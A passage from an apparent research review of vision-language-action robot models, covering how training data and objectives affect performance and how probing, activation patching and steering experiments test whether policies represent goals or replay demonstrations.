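*Qwen-VLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that controls several kinds of robot and navigates indoors. Its backbone has 4 billion parameters and its action expert about 1.15 billion. Robot manipulation made up 74.2% of the pretraining mixture, human hand movements 6.0%, and images with text 8.5%.

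Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning on actions alone with fine-tuning on actions plus image-text data. On LIBERO and on SimplerEnv's WidowX arm, the two did about equally well. Adding image-text data raised the success rate from 51.1% to 56.0% on RoboCasa-GR1, where a simulated humanoid works in cluttered kitchens, and from 81.8% to 86.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of two-armed tasks. They attribute the gains to the harder object recognition and more complicated instructions in those two benchmarks.

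This fits the results from π0.5 and Toyota, but the gains are under five points and come only from simulation. Since the backbone had already trained on images and text, the comparison again measures only the value of continuing to train on them.

Mixing data from different robots did not help by itself here. On the WidowX tasks, a policy trained only on WidowX data scored 62.8%, and policies also trained on the humanoid's data scored about 63%. On the humanoid's tasks, a policy trained only on the humanoid's data scored 53.4%, and policies also trained on WidowX data scored between 52% and 53%. The two robots have very different bodies, and the experiment used only two datasets, which may be too few to produce the benefits found in π0.5.

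Some knowledge about movement can transfer without any images. Wang and colleagues first trained the action expert to produce whole trajectories from only a written instruction and a description of the robot. With a mixture of about 20% computer-generated and 80% real trajectories, this stage raised later success on the WidowX tasks from 60.9% to 71.1%. With real trajectories alone, success was 51.0%, lower than without this stage. The best result came after 2,000 steps of this training, and by 40,000 steps the benefit had disappeared, with success at 60.4%.

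### Different objectives for the same robot data

The training objective matters as well as the data, since the same recordings can train a model to predict different things. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at the carmaker Li Auto, built a framework called VLAFlow to compare four objectives, using the same architecture and the same 5,000 or so hours of robot data for each. All four include π0's flow-matching loss on actions. Three add written descriptions of the movements, a prediction of the future scene, or both.

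For the future scene, the model predicts a set of features instead of an image. A separate video model, V-JEPA 2, computes features z from a later frame of the recording, and the VLA learns to produce a close estimate ẑ:

total loss = action loss + λ × ‖ẑ − z‖²

Features leave out much of the texture and lighting that the model would have to reproduce if it predicted a full image. The number λ sets how much the prediction counts.

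After pretraining, the team fine-tuned each model for the tests. The table shows percentage success rates in simulation. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting, wording and other details of the LIBERO tasks. The last three columns come from SimplerEnv.

| Training | LIBERO-Plus | WidowX arm | Google robot | Google robot, altered appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot pretraining, actions only | 59.9 | 59.6 | 75.7 | 60.4 |
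| No robot pretraining, future prediction | 66.1 | 71.9 | 75.2 | 51.6 |
| Pretrained on actions only | 68.8 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 55.5 |
| Pretrained with descriptions | 72.3 | 65.6 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| Pretrained with future prediction | 72.6 | 74.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Pretrained with both | 74.8 | 75.5 | 84.4 | 69.8 |

Pretraining on actions alone made the model worse at controlling Google's robot, although it helped on LIBERO-Plus and the WidowX arm. This suggests that robot data can hurt performance when it comes from many machines with different conventions and the model learns only to copy commands. Adding written descriptions brought the scores on Google's robot back close to those without robot pretraining.

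Future prediction helped much more. On the WidowX arm, it raised success from 59.6% to 71.9% without any robot pretraining, and pretraining on the 5,000 hours of robot data added less than three points. On Google's robot, however, future prediction helped only after pretraining.

The action expert also receives V-JEPA 2's features of the current frame, which the action-only model does not receive. These features probably don't explain the result on their own, since a version that used them without learning to predict the future scored only 62.0% on the WidowX arm. The SimplerEnv figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate every score slightly. Xia and colleagues did not test on real robots.

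Predicting the future scene comes closer than plain imitation to teaching a model what actions do, because the loss includes what happened next. But to prevent a shortcut, Xia and colleagues kept the model from using the action it was generating to make the prediction, which therefore depends only on the current scene and the instruction. The model learns what usually happens when a demonstrator carries out an instruction, not what would happen after each of several possible movements.

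### Human hands as another robot body

People handle objects all day, so video of their hands could be far more plentiful than robot recordings. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested whether π0.5 could learn directly from such video. They found that it could, but only after pretraining on sufficiently varied robot data.

The team treated a person as one more kind of robot. People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they repeated a task. Software tracked 17 points on each hand, and the team used the palm and two fingers to define a position and orientation like those of a robot's gripper. They used the change in this pose as the action. The team did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the model had to learn from robot data alone when to close the gripper.

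Kareer and colleagues collected 14 hours of human data for four tests. For each test, they fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human data for the new situation and robot data for the most similar known task. In two tests, the robot had to tidy a spice rack or a dresser top in a home that appeared only in the human data. The third added new objects to a table-clearing task. In the fourth, the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons, but only the human data showed them being sorted by colour.

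| Task | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Spice rack, success | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser, success | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table, score | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs, accuracy | 57% | 78% |

The egg test is the most informative, because a robot that ignored colour would pick the right one of the two cartons about half the time. The robot trained without human data did little better than that. It could already pick up and place an egg, and training on the human recordings added the rule for where each egg should go.

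To find out what made this possible, the team repeated the experiment from six starting points. The first was the VLM with no robot training (0%). Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available scene-task combinations, using only the types of robot in the tests. The last had trained on the full π0.5 mixture, which adds many other robots. Human data gave no benefit at 0% or 25%. On the dresser task it gave none at 50% either, and may have done some harm. The gains were substantial from 75%, and adding other robots increased them further.

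Egg sorting separates this effect from a general improvement in the model. As pretraining became more varied, the policy trained with human data kept improving at this task after the policy trained without it had stopped. More varied pretraining therefore seems to have made the model better at learning from human data, as well as better at robot tasks. The study covered only four tasks and six starting points, too few to locate a threshold precisely. Pretraining on a larger share of the scenes and tasks presumably also meant more data, so variety may not be the only cause.

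Kareer and colleagues also plotted the backbone's internal states for human and robot recordings. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot states formed separate groups, and with more varied pretraining the groups overlapped. The team concludes that the model had learned a shared representation of human and robot bodies. This is plausible, but the plots show only that overlap and transfer increased together. Changing the internal states and measuring the effect on transfer would be stronger evidence.

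Human data improved the robot's movements as well as its choice of the next subtask. On the spice and dresser tasks, the team used human data to train only the subtask predictions, only the movements, or both, and training both worked best. When they used human data only for the movements, the model kept writing "pick up the spice bottle" long after the robot had picked it up. When they used it only for the subtask predictions, the robot misapplied correct commands and reached for bottles that were already on the tray.

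Human data was about as useful as a similar amount of data from the target robot for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser, but clearly less useful for clearing the table. Data from a different robot arm also helped less than data from the target robot at clearing the table. Both results support treating people as another embodiment, whose data is usually less useful than the target robot's own.

Toyota's results on human video seem to contradict those of Kareer and colleagues. Lin and colleagues found that action codes from video helped when robot data was scarce and lost their value as robot data grew. But they learned those codes from changes between video frames, without tracking the hands, and used them for general pretraining, whereas Kareer and colleagues measured hand positions in videos of almost exactly the task they later tested. General video may help a model that has little robot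 data, while a specific demonstration may help only a model that can already relate a hand to a gripper.

### Whether robot data helps away from robots

If learning to move improves a model's general understanding of space or of cause and effect, the model should also do better on tasks that involve no robot. Researchers could test this fairly by training two copies of a VLM on the same images and text, adding robot trajectories for only one of them, and comparing both on ordinary vision-language benchmarks.

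Lin and colleagues come fairly close to such a test. They took the backbones out of their trained policies and measured image understanding, spatial reasoning and planning. After training on robot actions alone, the backbone could no longer produce language. When image questions were added to the training data, it scored higher than the original PaliGemma 2 on most benchmarks, with the largest gains in spatial reasoning and questions about real scenes. Adding recordings from other robots, descriptions of robot movements or descriptions of human video brought no improvement over the original.

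The policy trained on all the useful kinds of data together had a better backbone than the original, and it came close to PaliGemma 2 Mix, a version that Google had tuned to follow instructions. The image questions had produced most of these gains when the team added them alone, and PaliGemma 2 Mix reached this level without robot data, so the gains should not be credited to robot training.

Wang and colleagues report that training Qwen-VLA on actions improved its control of robots but could slightly lower its scores on some vision-language and navigation tests.

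Two other projects connect robots with computer use. Microsoft's Magma trains one model on both screen and robot data. A good score on screen tasks could come from either kind of data, so finding out whether the robot data helps requires comparing versions trained with and without it. D2E tests the reverse, whether training on desktop gameplay helps a model control robots.

There is little controlled evidence so far, and it points to no gain or a small loss. The backbones in the Toyota and Qwen studies have only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and results might differ for much larger models, as they did for the largest PaLM-E.

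## Whether the models represent goals or repeat demonstrations

When a person puts a can in a drawer, their aim explains their movements, but a policy can predict those movements without having that aim or any other. If every recording from one kitchen shows a can going into a drawer, a policy can fit the data by producing that movement whenever it receives an image of that kitchen. Representing the aim helps in training only if it improves the predictions, and whether it does depends mostly on the recordings.

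### When the scene already determines the task

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put this in terms of information. For an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a, the information that the instruction adds about the action is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If ten instructions are equally common in a scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the scene always comes with the same instruction, it is zero, and the instruction cannot improve the prediction. In many robot datasets it is close to zero, because operators repeat one task many times in a fixed scene.

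Lian and colleagues trained a policy with images but no instructions to see how well it could perform LIBERO's simulated tasks. In three of LIBERO's four suites, each scene has one task, but in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
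| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

The policy succeeded about 10% of the time on the ten Goal tasks, as would a policy that picked one of them at random and did it perfectly. High scores on the other three suites are therefore very weak evidence that a policy uses language.

The same shortcut exists to some extent in real recordings. On data from the WidowX arm and Google's robot, the training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The instructions did carry some information, since the loss was more than 50% higher without them, though Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

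### Causal confusion

Even when the recordings contain the right cue, a policy may learn a different one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This policy predicts the recorded actions well, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy may never brake for a pedestrian. If engineers mask the dashboard in the training images, the same network learns to attend to the pedestrian.

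Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in Pong and several other control tasks. The policies still predicted held-out recordings almost perfectly, but some needed many more demonstrations to perform well, and others never did. In an earlier driving experiment they cite, a policy that also received the car's past path predicted the recordings better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

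Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on long histories can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. This is one reason most VLAs receive only the current time step.

Recordings alone generally cannot show which cue the demonstrator used. De Haan and colleagues propose intervening, either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by running candidate policies and measuring their reward. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including policies whose actions depend on the camera's viewpoint, and concludes that causal confusion remains unsolved.

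### A model's own actions as evidence

A further problem arises when a model starts choosing actions instead of predicting someone else's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of this expert, but nobody tells it where the prize is.

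In every recording, the opened box contains the prize. When the model itself has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize:

P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½

The "do" marks an action that the model chose for itself. Such an action is no evidence about where the prize is, because the model chose without knowing. For a hidden task θ, an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating are

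P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The first formula has the extra factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a if the task were θ. A model that keeps this factor for its own actions treats them as evidence about the task, as if an expert who knew the task had chosen them. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They solve it by dropping the factor, which requires knowing the causal structure of the problem.

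A robot could make a similar mistake when told "bring me the cup" with two cups on the table. If the demonstrators always knew which cup the speaker meant, a gripper near the left-hand cup in the recordings meant that the speaker wanted that cup. When the policy's own gripper happens to drift left, the next image shows it near the left-hand cup, and the policy may continue towards that cup only because of the drift.

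Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is limited when the observation already shows what the task is. A clear instruction usually identifies the task, so their argument applies to VLAs mainly when the instruction is vague or the policy makes little use of it.

### Near-perfect scores and small changes

LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger changes. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all scored above 90% on the standard tests, but moving the objects cut scores on LIBERO-Goal to 0% for OpenVLA and π0 and to at most 38% for π0.5. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper on the empty place where the bottle usually stood. It also made almost the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

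The policy also had trouble combining familiar tasks. It could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction included both.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives percentage success rates for four of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is the later version of OpenVLA with continuous output.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Reworded instruction | Objects added or moved |
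|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |

Adding extra objects barely affected the performance of several models, but moving the target lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had largely memorised positions. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning, also did badly when the starting pose changed. Its score fell from 97.5% to 36.7%, about as far as OpenVLA-OFT's, so some training based on results had evidently not removed the weakness.

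Later models have surpassed some of these figures. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a policy that also predicts future images scored 87.8% over all the LIBERO-Plus changes, 2.1 points above π0.5, which implies about 85.7% for π0.5. With different starting poses, the policy scored 96.2%, so the collapse of earlier models under such changes was not an inevitable result of imitation training. A high score on reworded instructions is harder to interpret, because a policy that ignored language would also be unaffected by rewording.

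### Changed, missing and negated instructions

A better test keeps the scene fixed and changes the requested object. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoded but Not in Control* with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. They replaced the target's name with that of another object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the training data had included all these objects. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the arm went for each object.

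| Test | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Two world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as actions, did no better in simulation, so this training evidently doesn't ensure that a policy does what the user asks.

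But the instruction still affected the policies' behavior. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. The effect of an empty instruction varies widely between models. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time on LIBERO-Object, while π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time and SmolVLA, a small open model, never succeeded. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not identify the task, success fell to 12% for OpenVLA-OFT and 5.8% for π0.5.

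OpenVLA often performs a task it has been told not to do. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, told it not to do one of the LIBERO-Goal tasks, using phrases such as "never" and "you must not". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts and stalled in the rest. On matched tasks and starting positions, it completed the task in 76 of 92 attempts when told not to and in 81 when told to. None of the ten instructions in its fine-tuning data contained a negation, so a policy that learned only to associate those instructions with movements would not have learned to respond to negation. Srivastava and Aqlan also changed the instruction partway through a task, and the robot switched to the new task in only 35% of attempts.

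Some errors look more like misinterpreted instructions than ignored ones. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 tasks outside their fine-tuning set. In about half of the instructions that failed, the policy had misinterpreted a spatial phrase. For example, it took "the middle bowl" to mean the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the one in the middle of the row.

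*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) offers an explanation for many of these cases: language affects which familiar behaviour the policy produces, even if that behaviour isn't what the instruction asks for. When LIBERO-Goal instructions were altered, the policy performed other demonstrated tasks. In another test, the policy chose the wrong object but followed it when it was moved. This is adaptive behaviour, the first of the three senses of agency, but it is directed at an object the user did not request.

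Nearly all of these tests use policies fine-tuned on small datasets in which the scene predicts the task, so they are poor evidence about policies trained on more varied data. π0.5, for example, usually chose the right unfamiliar object in Physical Intelligence's own tests. Engineers can also reduce the problem without new recordings. Lian and colleagues added a training term that rewards actions from which the instruction can be inferred, which raised success on simulated WidowX tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a method that strengthens the effect of the instruction while the robot is running. It raised task success on real robots by 17.2% on average.

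### Information a model holds and information it uses

A policy that goes for the wrong object may still encode the name of the right one in its internal values, or activations. Researchers check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict something from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present and easy to read out, but the rest of the network may not use it.

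Grant and colleagues could identify the category of prompt a model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, from its activations with over 99% accuracy in all five VLAs they tested. In four of the five, the prompt had much less influence than the image whenever the scene made the task clear. Jiang and colleagues could likewise identify the newly requested object from the activations of policies that went for the old one.

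Negation is the clearest example. A probe on an early layer of OpenVLA perfectly distinguished "not" from harmless added words. But a second probe, trained to predict which task the robot would carry out, made much the same predictions for "do X" and "do not do X". The model encoded the word "not", but the word had no detectable effect on which task it carried out.

To find out what controls an action, researchers have to change something inside the network. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add or overwrite values to push the activations in a chosen direction. If the robot arm then moves differently, those activations affected its movement.

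### Steering speed, grasp and choice of object

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons with a recognisable meaning. In the layers they studied, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's running state, which makes some output words more likely and others less. They grouped neurons whose top words were about speed, such as "fast" or "slow", and set all the neurons in a group to a high value. In OpenVLA, on ten long simulated tasks, activating the "fast" group produced movements about 28% larger on average than activating the "slow" group.

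This is surprising, because the training data included no description of what any action token does. The model presumably learned from the demonstrations to connect the word "fast" with large movements. But speed describes how the robot moves, so a policy can repeat a demonstration more quickly without representing the result.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, came closer to goals. They first fitted linear observers, which are much like probes, to OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. Each observer estimates a quantity from the average activation x in a layer:

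estimate = Wᵀx + b

If the estimate falls outside the desired range, a controller adds the smallest correction that brings it back to the edge of the range:

correction = (edge − estimate) × W / ‖W‖²

The robot's position was easier to read than its next movement in every model. The team then used the controller on π0.5 while the model ran a simulated or real arm. The table shows the percentage of the time that the robot did what the researchers wanted. The first row is from simulation and the others are from a real arm.

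| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Changed prompt | Internal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 73 |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14 | 46 | 74 |
| Pick a banana instead of a fork | 52 | 40 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl instead of a plastic one | 48 | 62 | 100 |

Each real-arm figure comes from 50 attempts. π0.5 therefore has internal states that affect which object the arm picks up, and do so more reliably than a change of wording does. These states fit part of the definition of a goal representation. Grant and colleagues object that steering a single feature can't separate an object from where it stood in training. A state that seems to represent a banana might instead represent reaching towards the spot where the banana was.

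### Replaying a movement in a new scene

Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy represents goals or repeats demonstrations by recording its activations during one task and inserting them, step by step, while it performed another task in a different scene. If the inserted activations represented the goal "pick up the cup", the arm should move toward the cup in the new scene, but if they represented a path through space, it should follow the path from the first task.

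π0.5's movements matched the recorded task better than the new one at 99.6% of the time steps counted, and OpenVLA-OFT's did at 96.4%. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). These percentages exclude time steps at which the movement resembled both tasks about equally, which made up 60% of all steps for X-VLA.

The team repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. Inserting the activations for stacking blocks made the robot stack blocks in all 26 attempts, although it was instructed to put a toy in a bowl. When the researchers swapped the two tasks, the robot followed the inserted activations in 18 of 26 attempts. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 attempts and closed its gripper on air or on whatever block was there.

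Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", which seems too strong for π0.5. They inserted activations into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every step and at every position in the action chunk. Little computation remains between those layers and the motor commands, so it's not surprising that copying the activations copies the movement. Without the insertion, the same policy went to the displaced object. The experiment shows that the final layers encode a particular path, but an earlier part of the network could have computed that path from the current image.

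The earlier parts of the models seem to select the task. When Grant and colleagues gave the models no instruction and edited the backbone's activations at the positions where the instruction would have been, four of the five models resumed the correct task. Random edits had no such effect. They conclude that the backbone encodes the goal and the action expert encodes the coordinates, though their evidence for this division comes mainly from SmolVLA and is weaker for the other models.

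### Where the instruction takes effect

Srivastava and Aqlan traced this selection through OpenVLA, which has no separate action expert. They used LIBERO-Goal because only the instruction can determine which task the robot does. The first action depended mostly on activations at the words of the instruction up to about layer 12 of 32, and from layer 16 onwards mostly on those at the position from which the model generates its first action token.

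Whether an edit changed the robot's task depended on where it was made. Adding a fixed vector, computed from other episodes, at the instruction's words in layer 8 made the robot do a different task in 12 of 18 attempts. Fixed vectors and single patches between layers 12 and 20 failed in all 158 attempts, apparently because later action tokens still had access to the original instruction. At layer 24, redirecting the robot required replacing the activations for every action token, which worked in 15 of 18 attempts.

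This meets the causal half of the definition of a goal representation, since changing an internal state changes which task the robot does. It is less clear what that state represents. The edit in layer 8 acts on the words of the instruction and may just swap one instruction for another. The edits in layer 24 copy so much from the other run that they nearly copy its actions. Because the scene never changed, a state that means "the bowl is on the stove" would have the same effect here as one that means "make the movement learned for this sentence". Researchers could test which meaning is right by moving the stove before making the edit.

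*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested π0.5 in scenes where the target object had been moved. An object's name can affect this model's actions by two routes. In the first, information about the name passes to positions in the image, which the action expert then reads. In the second, the action expert reads the instruction directly. With neither route blocked, the arm reached the relocated target in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the first route reduced this to 0, and blocking the second raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts even with the second route blocked.

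π0.5 can find a named object in a new place and use that location to move, but the direct route often overrides this with a habitual movement. Most attempts still failed after the researchers blocked that route, so it was not the only problem. These results are still better evidence than probing that the policy connects a word with an object. This connection could support adaptive behaviour, although it represents an object's location rather than an outcome.

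Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied how changes in wording affect the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They changed the instructions in five ways for 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO tasks and estimated how much each layer contributed to the change in the flow-matching loss. Removing the instruction or reversing a direction, such as "left" for "right", had a strong effect on both models, while synonyms and the names of absent objects had comparatively little.

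In GR00T N1.7, reversing the directions in an instruction changed the predicted action a lot but barely changed the overall arrangement of the model's activations, so a small internal change can affect the action more than a large one. The results for π0.5 are less reliable because Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a fast approximation to activation patching, and its results correlated with those of exact patching at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so the study shows that a word influences the action but not that the action suits the new instruction.

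### Whether written reasoning drives the movement

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they move, a method called embodied chain-of-thought. The text might include a plan, the next subtask and an object's location. Kadam and Parsa report that training OpenVLA to do this raised its success rate by 28 percentage points without more robot data. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 alternates between reasoning in words and acting.

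Better performance does not show that the robot follows the text. Learning to write about a scene may improve the network's internal features, which could help even if the text itself had no effect. Something similar happened in Toyota's experiments, where policies that had learned to describe the next movement did at least as well when they skipped the description. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied CoT faithfulness gap" for cases where the written plan and the result of the actions differ.

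In a model called DeepThinkVLA, the reasoning text drives the movement. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested this directly on LIBERO-Goal by changing the reasoning text and leaving everything else alone. Giving the model an instruction with the wrong object lowered its success rate. Replacing its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction then raised success by 47.8 percentage points, although the instruction was still wrong.

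*RoboSemanticBench* (2026) found the opposite in another model. In its arithmetic tasks, the robot has to work out an answer and pick up the matching block. In 89.9% of the attempts in which the robot grasped a block but failed the task, the written reasoning was correct but the arm took the wrong block. This shows that the arm's movement can fail to match a correct written answer, but not how often that happens overall, because the figure excludes successful attempts.

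Reasoning text that influences a robot's movement can also make the movement worse. *In-Context VLA* (2026) examined the failures of a policy that generated its own reasoning and found that it often wrote fluent text that did not match the scene, which misdirected the arm. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to score whether reasoning matches the scene and whether its steps fit together. Using that score as a reward made a policy 1.6 times as responsive to rare, altered situations, but the score does not measure whether the text causes the movement.

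The same kind of swap is therefore needed to test whether Gemini Robotics 1.5's reasoning drives its actions, since a readable plan does not show that it does. Even in DeepThinkVLA, the reasoning could work as a second instruction that selects a learned movement. The policy would then have a goal in words, but the movement could still be a repeated demonstration.

### Before and after action training

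All these experiments used models that already control robots, so they cannot show whether action training created the internal states that select a task. A VLM may have had these states before action training, since its training data includes many descriptions of people pursuing goals. No published study appears to compare a VLM's goal representations before and after action training.

A few studies come close to testing whether the models represent goals. Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of PaliGemma and of π0, and checked whether each neuron's top words shared a theme. The proportion of neurons whose words did was similar in both models. Action training had left many concepts in place, including "slow", but the comparison did not involve goals.

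*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) tracked π0's activations during fine-tuning on actions alone. At first, the activations formed clear groups by task, such as picking up a spoon or closing a cabinet. These groups gradually broke down, and the robot tended to do better in unfamiliar conditions when more of them survived. Jiang and colleagues saw a related change in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, whose activations grouped by object before fine-tuning and by scene afterwards. Both results suggest that narrow action training can weaken whatever task structure a model has. But both comparisons seem to start with models already trained on robot data, so they don't show whether that earlier, broader training created the structure.

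*Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) compares how the original VLM interprets a reworded instruction with how the GR00T N1.7 policy built from it acts. It covers only two tasks, which differ in a single word, and compares the VLM's interpretation of that word with the policy's resulting action.

A fuller test would start with a VLM that has never trained on robot data. Researchers would look for an internal state that predicts the intended result, such as the bowl being on the stove, and alter it to see whether the VLM's written plan changes. After action training, they would move the stove to a new place, alter the same state, and watch the arm. If the arm took the bowl to the stove, action training would have connected an existing goal representation to movement. If such a state appeared only after action training, the robot data would probably have produced it.

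## Learning from results as well as demonstrations

Almost all the policies described so far learned only to copy recorded actions. *FoRe* (2026) notes that recordings of successful attempts give a policy little guidance on retrying after a failed grasp. In 2025, several groups began training VLAs on the robots' own attempts, together with a signal of how well each attempt went. Physical Intelligence included that signal in the model's input. Others trained in simulation with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely.

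### RECAP step by step

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Physical Intelligence's RECAP method. The researchers started from π0.6, a successor to π0.5 with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and a larger action expert. Their new model, π∗0.6, receives one extra piece of text before it generates a movement: "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

The team first pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, with these labels included. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a single task, such as making espresso, and improved it by repeating a cycle:

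1. The robot attempts the task many times. An operator watches some of the attempts and can take over to correct a mistake. People then label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. The team trains a value function, a separate network that takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how far the robot is from success.
3. From these predictions, a program computes the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse things went than expected.
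4. The team trains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with each action's label as an input.

When the robot works on its own, the program always supplies the positive label.

The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 for a final step that ends in success, and a large negative number for one that ends in failure. A value of −3,000 therefore means roughly that the robot needs 3,000 more steps. With V for the value function, the advantage of an action is

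advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

These robots take 50 steps per second. Suppose a robot tries to fold the same T-shirt twice. In both attempts, the shirt lies flat on the table and the value function predicts another minute of work.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in the next second | the grippers take hold of the shirt | a gripper misses and wrinkles the shirt |
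| Value before | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| Value one second later | −2,800 | −3,100 |
| Rewards in between | −50 | −50 |
| Advantage | +150 | −150 |

If everything had gone as expected, the value would have risen to −2,950 and the advantage would have been zero. The team set a threshold for each task, usually so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% did, because the policy already succeeded but worked slowly. With a threshold of 100, the action in attempt 1 gets a positive label and the action in attempt 2 gets a negative one.

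Each moment in an attempt gets its own label, so the good grasp in attempt 1 stays positive even if the robot later drops the shirt. If an operator takes over in attempt 2, all the operator's actions count as positive, on the assumption that people correct mistakes well.

### What the label does to the policy

The policy is still trained to predict the recorded action, but it now receives the label as an extra input. Suppose the robot grips the shirt by the collar in 20% of the recordings and by a sleeve in 80%, and that 60% of the collar grips and 10% of the sleeve grips are labelled positive. Positive collar grips then make up 12% of the recordings and positive sleeve grips 8%, so a policy that always receives the positive label should grip the collar 60% of the time, rather than 20%.

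Amin and colleagues can strengthen this effect at run time. They leave the label out of 30% of the training examples, so the model also learns what happens without it, and they can combine the two predictions:

new probability ∝ π(action) × [π(action | positive) / π(action)]^β

With β = 1, the robot grips the collar 60% of the time, as before. With β = 2, the weights are 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 for the collar and 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2 for the sleeve, so it grips the collar 90% of the time. But a high β can push movements to the edge of what the model has learned and make them too aggressive. The team mostly relied on the threshold instead, and used β between 1.5 and 2.5 where it helped.

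### Espresso, laundry and boxes

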